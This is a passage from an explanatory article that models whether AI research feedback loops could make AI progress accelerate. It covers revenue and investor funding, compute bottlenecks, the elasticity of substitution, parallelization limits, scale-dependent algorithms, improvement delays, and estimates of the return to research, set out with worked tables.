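|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, which improves algorithms | 0.5 × 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.75 |
| More capable AI raises output, which buys training compute and makes AI more capable | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| More capable AI raises output, which buys computing power for research and improves algorithms | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.10 |

The algorithmic loop alone is too weak to make growth accelerate, but the total is 1.05, so growth does accelerate. If the effect of capability on output were below a third of a per cent instead of 0.4 per cent, the total would be less than one and growth would not accelerate.

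The loop through training compute doesn't need algorithmic progress, because developers can sell AI and use the revenue to buy chips and train larger models. If this loop's strength alone exceeded one, developers could accelerate without changing their methods.

Output in this model can mean a country's GDP, but there is little evidence so far that the loop is strong at that level. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

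But output can also mean the revenue of a single AI firm, and then the feedback loop can be strong long before GDP changes. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, citing Epoch AI's estimate that leading developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If customers pay for a better model, the firm can afford more chips, whether or not those customers become measurably more productive.

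For the same reason, a developer can fail to benefit from its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which are useful to the wider economy. A model that is much better at speeding up training code might bring in few new customers. The algorithmic loop would then strengthen while the revenue loop stayed weak.

The firm-level reading also assumes that the developer can buy chips without driving up their price. This is reasonable for a small firm, but less so for a large one or for several that expand together. Suppose that all developers double their spending on chips while supply rises by only 50 per cent. The price rises by a third, and each developer gets 50 per cent more chips for twice the money. In the example above, the two revenue channels would then contribute about 0.18 instead of 0.30, and the total would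 fall from 1.05 to 0.93. A modeller who measured the loop at one growing firm and applied the result to the whole industry would wrongly predict acceleration.

Rivalry causes a similar error. If a developer's new revenue comes from a rival's customers, the rival can afford fewer chips. The first developer's feedback loop is as strong as before, but the rival's loss offsets much of the computing power that the first developer adds to the industry.

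Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the condition with economic loops. They leave these loops out of their calibration because including them requires five more elasticities, and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

### Spending ahead of revenue

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing rose by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity rose by more than 200 per cent and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000 per cent. If we treat these lower bounds as exact, spending grew 2.4-fold a year, capacity threefold and output 21-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 25 per cent more capacity each year, and the remaining sevenfold increase in output came from quality, largely through better algorithms.

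At present, then, higher spending adds far more computing power than better value for money does. This is consistent with the large weight on hardware research in Davidson and colleagues' condition, because that weight measures how strongly hardware would respond if AI greatly increased hardware research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, rather than customers, finance most of the developers' budgets, based on what they expect AI to earn. They suggest replacing output in the model with the developer's budget. The modeller then needs to know how much extra money a gain in capability brings in from customers and investors together.

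This can change the result completely. Suppose a developer's annual budget consists of $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion from investors, and a better model raises its revenue by 10 per cent. If investors provide the same amount as before, the budget grows by 4 per cent. If the model convinces them that progress is speeding up and they provide 50 per cent more, it grows by 34 per cent. If they had hoped for more and cut their funding by a third, it shrinks by 16 per cent.

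The equations also omit the effect of investors' expectations on progress. Investors who expect fast progress pay for chips that help bring it about, and progress slows if they lose confidence. The same technology could therefore advance quickly or slowly depending on what investors expect. A modeller who estimates the revenue loop during a boom will attribute some of the effect of investors' optimism to the technology.

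Investors appear to expect very large productivity gains from AI. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter infers these expectations from the amounts invested. For the last dollar of AI investment to break even, productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. Wachter contrasts this approach with existing forecasts, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. Investors and Acemoglu could both be wrong, but if growth is anywhere near his figure, investment will stop long before the feedback loop has run several times.

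Investors can also slow the growth of computing power without losing confidence. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next stage. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer between checks and computing power grows more slowly. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion of long-run trends, one speaker expected growth in computing power to fall below its rate of about fivefold a year within roughly two years, and thought it probably already had.

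The size of the economy sets a further limit. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts the American economy at $30 trillion and estimates that above-trend spending on data centres and related equipment made GDP 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger in the second quarter of 2025. That increase came from building the data centres and would have occurred even if the AI in them were useless, so it does not measure how much AI raises output.

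If AI spending began at 1 per cent of the economy and kept growing by 140 per cent a year, it would reach 10 per cent of today's economy in 2.6 years and equal all of it in 5.3 years. The spending trend therefore has to break within roughly the six years that the simulation covers, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that developers "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration. Local opposition may slow expansion earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

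A developer's revenue can grow quickly while AI is a small part of the economy, because customers can shift spending to it from other things. As AI's share rises, they have less spending left to shift, and the effect of capability on revenue falls towards its effect on GDP. A developer that has relied on its revenue loop will then also need the wider economy to grow. A model that holds the strength of this loop constant will therefore overestimate how long the developer can accelerate.

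## Allowing for bottlenecks in research

The thresholds in the last section assume that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, which may not be true of research. If AI systems write code a thousand times faster than people but can't judge which experiments are worth running, a developer still has to wait for people to judge that.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is one or more, research effort can grow without limit even when one input stays fixed. If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits how far research effort can grow. If σ is zero, more of the plentiful input adds nothing to research effort.

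Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, AI takes over nine of them, and the same people as before do the tenth. The table shows total research effort as a multiple of what it was when people did all ten.

| AI output on the nine tasks, compared with people's | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 1 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
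| 1,000 times | 1 | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |
| unlimited | 1 | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold improvement in AI raises research effort more than fivefold, but the third raises it by only 8 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in AI output raises research effort by 0.9 per cent at the start, but by only 0.08 per cent once AI output has risen a hundredfold. The feedback from AI to research therefore weakens as AI improves, and progress that accelerates at first may slow later.

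The developer can ease the bottleneck by moving everyone to the tenth task. Ten times as many people then work on it, so the limit rises from 10 to 100.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), call such tasks weak links and argue that they limit the growth explosion. As machines get cheaper at the tasks they can do, those tasks shrink as a share of total cost. The remaining human tasks then make up most of the cost, so better machines make less difference. Economists call this the Baumol effect. On this view, automation can speed up growth, but only gradually.

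Davidson and colleagues reply to this kind of argument in the final part of their 2026 paper. They argue that the set of human tasks can shrink, and that if automation spreads fast enough, the bottleneck need not stop research effort from growing. In the example, people do 10 per cent of the tasks and research effort can rise at most 100-fold. If AI learns to do half of the tenth task, people can concentrate on the remaining 5 per cent, and the limit rises to 400-fold. With σ at 0.5, every further halving of the human share raises the limit fourfold. If the halving continues, research effort can grow without end, even though people always have something left to do.

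Both arguments allow for bottlenecks, but they differ on how quickly the human share shrinks compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is zero, halving the human share only doubles the limit, so automation has to spread faster than it would if σ were higher.

### Why acceleration needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how fast is fast enough. In this model, "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is the output that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do becomes more efficient, not more capable. The developer has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers, and divides both among the tasks to get the most research done.

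The next table applies the model to a developer with 100 human researchers, again with σ at 0.5. It gives total research effort, measured in human researchers. AI labour is efficiency multiplied by the number of chips.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 |
| 80% | 900 | 2,120 | 2,500 |
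| 90% | 1,000 | 5,260 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it more efficient soon stops helping, because 100 people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at 900, making AI capable of more tasks soon stops helping as well, because the developer still has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers in total and automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Once AI can do more than 90 per cent of the tasks, people return to tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers, which capability gains can't do.

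Tadepalli uses the same law of motion as before, except that A now stands for the general level of AI technology, which has no natural unit. When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

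If efficiency rises one for one with A, η is 1 and the efficiency condition becomes the earlier rule that λ must exceed β. The capability condition is the same test applied to the limit that human tasks impose, which rises by μ/(1 − σ) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A. If λ is 1, β is 0.8, σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the limit rises by 0.6 per cent while the difficulty of finding ideas rises by 0.8 per cent for the same rise in A, so growth eventually slows, however fast efficiency improves. If μ were 0.5 instead, the limit would rise by 1 per cent and the capability condition would hold.

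### How close AI research is to meeting both conditions

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a return, and the condition holds when that return is above one. The efficiency return is the return to research measured by the growth of AI labour instead of A. The capability return is the return to research measured by the growth of the human limit.

To calculate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The average fall is about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI developers grew about 2.4-fold. That gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

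Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none that is longer. In METR's collection of test tasks, each doubling of the horizon covers about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Better software alone would therefore shrink the human share by more than two-thirds a year. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

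Both intervals include one, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, the capability condition alone in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing the other five inputs combined.

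The high capability return is based on little data. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. Tadepalli's range also includes values at which the horizon covers the remaining work much more slowly, and values of σ as low as zero. Either change alone reduces the return to about 1.4, but together they reduce it to 0.54.

A more basic problem is that tasks may stay with humans for reasons other than length. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which many research decisions lack. A senior researcher may need only ten minutes to decide to drop a failing project, but an AI system that can program for days may still make that decision badly. If enough decisions are like this, the share of tasks left to humans will shrink more slowly than the growth in time horizons suggests.

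The model may be too pessimistic in other respects. In it, AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient worker, and AI never takes over the last human tasks.

A developer could find out which condition is holding it back by changing one input at a time. If doubling the number of AI researchers barely increases its output of useful improvements, human tasks are the bottleneck, and the developer should try to automate them or hire people to do them. If output rises nearly in proportion, AI labour is scarce, and the developer gains more from models that are cheaper to run. On Tadepalli's estimates, cheaper models matter more for long-run acceleration.

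### Experiments that need computing power

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out training and experiments, but Tadepalli calls experimental computing one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Even if experimental computing is counted as an ordinary research input, research inputs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the estimated efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

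If experiments and researchers are strong complements, the effect is larger still. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between computing power and research labour from changes in their relative price. When they counted all research computing as the input, σ was 2.58, so AI labour could make up for a lack of chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but zero is within the estimate's margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

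An invented example shows how the same data can support both results. Suppose that the price of computing power halves relative to wages and a developer responds by using six times as much per researcher. The developer seems to replace people with chips very readily, with σ at about 2.6. But suppose that the largest models have also grown, so a full-scale experiment now needs six times as much computing power. Each researcher then runs the same number of full-scale experiments as before, although the price of one has tripled. Measured this way, the developer has not substituted between researchers and experiments at all, and σ is zero.

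The higher estimate is closer to the truth if results from small experiments carry over to large models, because AI researchers can then run many small tests on a fixed stock of chips. The lower estimate is closer if a method has to work at full scale before anyone can trust it. Developers probably do both kinds of research, so neither estimate is likely to describe all of it. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research computing and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

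A developer can relax this limit by moving chips from customers to experiments, though this reduces its revenue. It can also learn to predict large-scale results from small runs, or use AI researchers to find faults in an experiment before it starts. More AI labour then substitutes for some computing power.

A long queue for chips would suggest that the limit is binding but wouldn't prove it, because researchers may queue to run experiments of little value. Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which a developer gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing. As an easier alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling researchers alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, experiments are the bottleneck.

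### Research that people or AI can't do in parallel

The duplication parameter λ already allows for some waste when many researchers work at once. But even with λ at 0.5, a 10,000-fold increase in research effort makes progress 100 times as fast, and a large enough increase could produce any speed.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. However many engineers join a factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test one change before they can build on it. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the most that current technology allows a developer to use at once. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past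 experience provides little evidence about the second limit. Automation could make the second limit the tighter one by adding researchers very quickly.

Two things limit parallel work in AI research. A training run is partly a chain of calculations where each step needs the previous result. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't speed up the chain as faster chips would. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI systems may coordinate better than people, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-off rise in the number of researchers a developer can use.

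Whether progress accelerates then depends on how fast the limit rises. In the earlier example of fully automated research, λ was 1, β was 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency took eight months. Suppose the limit binds from the start.

| Rise in the limit when efficiency rises by 1% | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 0.87 | 2.3 months | about 62 months |
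| 0.9% | 0.93 | 4.3 months | about 119 months |
| 0.8% | 1 | 8 months | no finite total |

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the limit keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the limit changes nothing. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If the limit rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth stays exponential. A small change in a number that nobody has measured can double the time to an explosion or prevent it. If the limit binds, evidence that efficiency has grown faster than research inputs, such as a return of 1.07, is not enough to predict acceleration.

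The limit applies to the number of researchers, so a developer can get around part of it by making each AI system a better researcher. It can also invest in tools that divide work among agents and merge the results. Variety among the systems helps too, because, as Trammell points out, copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred copies may explore fewer ideas than a few people who think differently.

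Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for the same length of time. If a group of 1,000 makes hardly more progress than a group of 100, and its members mostly repeat each other's work, the limit binds at that size. The developer can then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much they raise the limit. The test keeps the time and the problem fixed because, over a long project, the gains also shrink as the easy ideas run out.

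### Algorithms that only pay off at large scale

The models so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and only the remaining 2.6-fold gain was available at every scale.

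Much of the gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some came from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger proportion of computing power in larger training runs. Developers that kept making their runs larger therefore gained far more from new algorithms than those that kept their runs small.

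In an earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for gains that vary with scale and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they changed one innovation at a time instead of comparing published models that differ in many ways. Their largest figures still depend on extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless regard the evidence that gains vary with scale as conclusive.

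If gains depend on scale, better algorithms may stop helping a developer whose training runs no longer grow. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The next table compares this with the usual assumption that capability is A × T.

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
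| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

Until A reaches T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Beyond that point, further improvements add nothing, and the feedback from algorithms through capability to research stops. Doubling T then raises capability fourfold, because it also lets the developer use algorithms it already has. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, but any weakening of the link from A to capability makes acceleration harder. A weaker link would also affect Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that acceleration requires 15 per cent more research effort per capability point, since they assume A and T are interchangeable.

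Training scale may limit the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. A method that helps only in large runs looks worthless in a small test, so a developer without the computing power for large tests may reject it. This gives some support to Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of σ.

Yet the historical record may exaggerate the problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that would suit a fixed amount of computing power, or for methods that need far more than anyone has. If training runs stopped growing, researchers might redirect their work and find gains that don't appear in the record. Historical data can't be used to test this, because training compute grew throughout the period.

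The 2.6-fold figure also doesn't show what a leading developer would gain at a fixed scale. A leading developer already runs very large models, so it can also use innovations that work only at that size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that when progress depends on scale, better algorithms may raise capability more for developers with larger fixed training budgets. This would favour leading developers over smaller rivals that copy their methods.

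A developer can relax the limit by buying more training compute. If it can't, it can direct its research towards methods that help at its present scale. To see whether the limit is binding, a developer can test each new method in training runs of several sizes and plot the saving. If the saving grows with size but is close to zero at the largest run the developer can afford, the method needs larger runs to be useful. One such method is weak evidence, but if most new methods show this pattern, the developer's algorithmic progress depends on the growth of its training runs.

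### The delay before an improvement helps research

Even without any of these limits, an improvement takes time to reach the researchers who could use it. Ord's result on generation time shows that such delays can rule out growth to infinity by a finite date. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks how these delays affect growth before that date.

Burtsev's model compares the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research with the extra difficulty that the gain creates. The ratio of the two is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. As with the feedback loops in the last section, gains grow with each development cycle if this number is above one and shrink if it is below one. The ratio doesn't depend on the delay, so a slow cycle can't turn an accelerating process into a slowing one.

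The delay does limit the speed. However much research the developer adds, an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a gain of at most 2.25 per cent after a year. If the cycle takes three months, the maximum is about 5 per cent. Burtsev uses a half-year delay in the main simulations, as a plausible assumption rather than an estimate.

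A developer could therefore pass the threshold without noticing. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a half-year cycle, an improvement grows by at most about 10 per cent in a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Some improvements are never used in further research because they fail a test, wait too long for review or don't work in the successor model. Burtsev includes the fraction that survives as a separate factor. If the reproduction number would be 1.6 with every gain in use, losing half of the gains lowers it to 0.8, which is too low for progress to sustain itself. Slow human review can therefore lower the reproduction number as well as delay improvements, if it leaves some results unused.

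A developer can shorten the cycle by giving new models to its own researchers before releasing them, by training successors more often, or by automating evaluation. It could also test less, but more faulty models and wrong results would enter its research, and the fraction of useful gains might fall. To check whether delay limits progress, the developer can record when it finds each improvement and when its researchers first use a model that contains it. If extra chips and researchers produce more improvements but this interval stays the same, and the gains from one generation to the next stop growing faster, the length of the cycle is holding back progress.

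## Estimating the strength of the feedback

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on elasticities that nobody can observe directly. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem to three numbers by treating research effort as a single quantity. Progress then accelerates if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

This is Cunningham and colleagues' earlier condition in a form that modellers can compare with data. The product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that follows when an initial 1 per cent gain raises capability and, in turn, research effort. Public data give rough values for the return to research and for the effect of efficiency on capability. There is almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, so they work out how large that effect would have to be to meet the condition.

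### The return to research

When growth is steady, the law of motion implies that the return to research (λ/β) equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Each growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.

Dividing the growth rates gives the wrong return when growth isn't steady. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true return is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. The developer then starts to increase effort ninefold a year. Efficiency takes time to catch up and rises only fourfold in the first year, so the estimated return is 0.63. A modeller who trusted that estimate would wrongly conclude that ideas had become much harder to find.

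Dividing one growth rate by the other can also overestimate the return. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used data from 2013 to 2024 on the chess program Stockfish. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of test games its developers ran, a proxy for research effort, grew by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. Fitting the law of motion to the whole series gave the 0.825 cited earlier, about a third as much. On the fitted values, Stockfish was improving faster than its research effort could sustain.

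The growth rate of research effort is an average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending. If researchers account for a third of spending and their number grows 2.3-fold a year, while experimental computing accounts for the rest and grows 3.7-fold, research effort grows 3.2-fold. A modeller can also subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But no standard price index suits AI research, because the price of computing falls rapidly while wages do not.

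Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing both triple every year, so the split of spending between them doesn't matter. They also assume that efficiency triples, which makes the return exactly 1. They leave out the computing power that runs AI researchers because no developer has published what share of its spending goes to it.

That omission matters more now. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in six months, mentioned earlier, was so fast that it would change the average even if this computing were a small share of spending. If it made up 5 per cent of research spending during those months, research effort would have been growing almost fivefold a year. Threefold progress in efficiency would then imply a return of 0.7 instead of 1. That figure would also be unreliable, because growth was far from steady.

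### From efficiency to capability

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across models, the score rises almost linearly with the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points.

The scale of the index is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the result. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, the slope would be 65 and each point would contribute a tenth as much to research, so the product of the two would stay the same.

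The slope measures the effect of more compute, but the condition depends on the effect of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two as equal, which is wrong if gains depend on scale (see the last section). The slope may also be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so comparing them with older models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes how the index is built, avoids this problem by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe.

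### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, progress accelerates only if the remaining elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a gain of one index point, the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

To see whether that is realistic, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. To reach 15 per cent per point, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

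Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, which are hard to interpret. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, self-reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, equivalent to 2 to 4 per cent per point. An experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

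The figure also describes people's own tasks, which are only part of research. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending. If their productivity quadruples and nothing else changes, research effort rises only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress more than Anthropic estimated. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's author guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress is a simple power law of productivity, a fourfold gain would increase it by about 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and 80 per cent on Redwood Research's guess.

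The 9 per cent figure may also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average and the effect of each point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20 per cent, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent points would have raised it by 15 per cent each, which is right at the threshold.

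Spending offers another way to estimate the same elasticity. A better model is worth as much as extra copies of the old one, and older studies imply that one index point equals 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If running AI researchers takes 10 per cent of research spending, one point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. For the increase to reach 15 per cent, at least half of all research spending would have to go on running AI. This estimate is much lower than the survey's, but it combines studies that used different tasks and model generations.

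Current feedback therefore looks too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is unreliable. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they meant it as a first draft.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates for 2012 to 2023. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate, with the growth of research effort held at threefold and the slope at 6.5.

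| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small training runs | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | The same study, largest training runs | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and others, 2025 | 1.14 | 13% |
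| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.00 | 8% |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho, 2026 | 2.10 | 7% |

At tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the reported fourfold gain in productivity exceeds it. The gain just reaches the threshold at about sevenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, where the gain falls short, though only narrowly at the upper end.

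The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first three rows cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The estimates by Whitfill and Ho cover the whole process, including the later training that makes a model useful. The ninefold figure covers only the models with the best algorithms at the time, and its range is threefold to 40-fold.

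An average can also depend on a single invention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 6,930-fold gain measured between 2012 and 2023. The gain averaged about 2.2-fold a year, but would have averaged about 1.25-fold without that switch. A developer that extrapolates the average assumes that inventions of similar importance will keep arriving.

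Prices are an even less reliable guide to algorithmic progress, because they also reflect cheaper hardware, sellers' pricing decisions and extra training that makes small models better. According to Tadepalli, the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. On one science benchmark, algorithms accounted for only about a 3.2-fold fall a year.

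The tenfold case is an illustration, because it changes one number and holds the others fixed. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, a slope of 6.5 would imply a gain of about 25 index points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16. If the tenfold estimate is right, the slope must therefore be below 6.5, unless Anthropic's training compute hardly grew. A slope of 4.2 would fit a gain of 16 points a year, but it would also raise the threshold to about 11 per cent, which the fourfold gain doesn't reach. A modeller who adopts a new estimate of algorithmic progress should check that it fits the observed growth in capability.

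### Why beta is hard to pin down

Estimates of the return itself also differ across studies of software research. The next table lists estimates that Tadepalli collected, and its last column shows the β that each implies if λ is 1.

| Field and source | Return to research | Range | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
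| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.21 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant field, although the underlying data are weak for the reasons given in an earlier section.

The last column depends on the assumption about λ. Erdil and colleagues estimated both parameters for Stockfish and got a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. A λ of 1 and a β of 1.21 give the same return, but with the higher β, the extra speed from a permanent increase in research effort fades about two and a half times as fast. A developer that wants to know how long an increase in research effort will keep progress fast therefore needs both parameters, not just their ratio.

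We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from most data. If A and R both grow exponentially, a high λ with a high β fits as well as a low λ with a low β. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the two series in American productivity data, so 67 years of observations carried about as much information on the separate parameters as three independent observations would. They couldn't even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect. The parameters were easier to estimate for the chess engine Stockfish because its testing effort rose and fell independently of its progress. AI developers have expanded steadily, so their records probably resemble the American data.

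It is also hard to isolate the effect of research effort on progress, because developers put more researchers and chips into work that looks promising. If that work then succeeds, a statistical estimate of the effect of the extra effort may include progress that would have happened anyway. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing research effort, such as an unexpected delay in a chip delivery. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event in the Stockfish data and found none that they trusted.

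### What developers report about their own research

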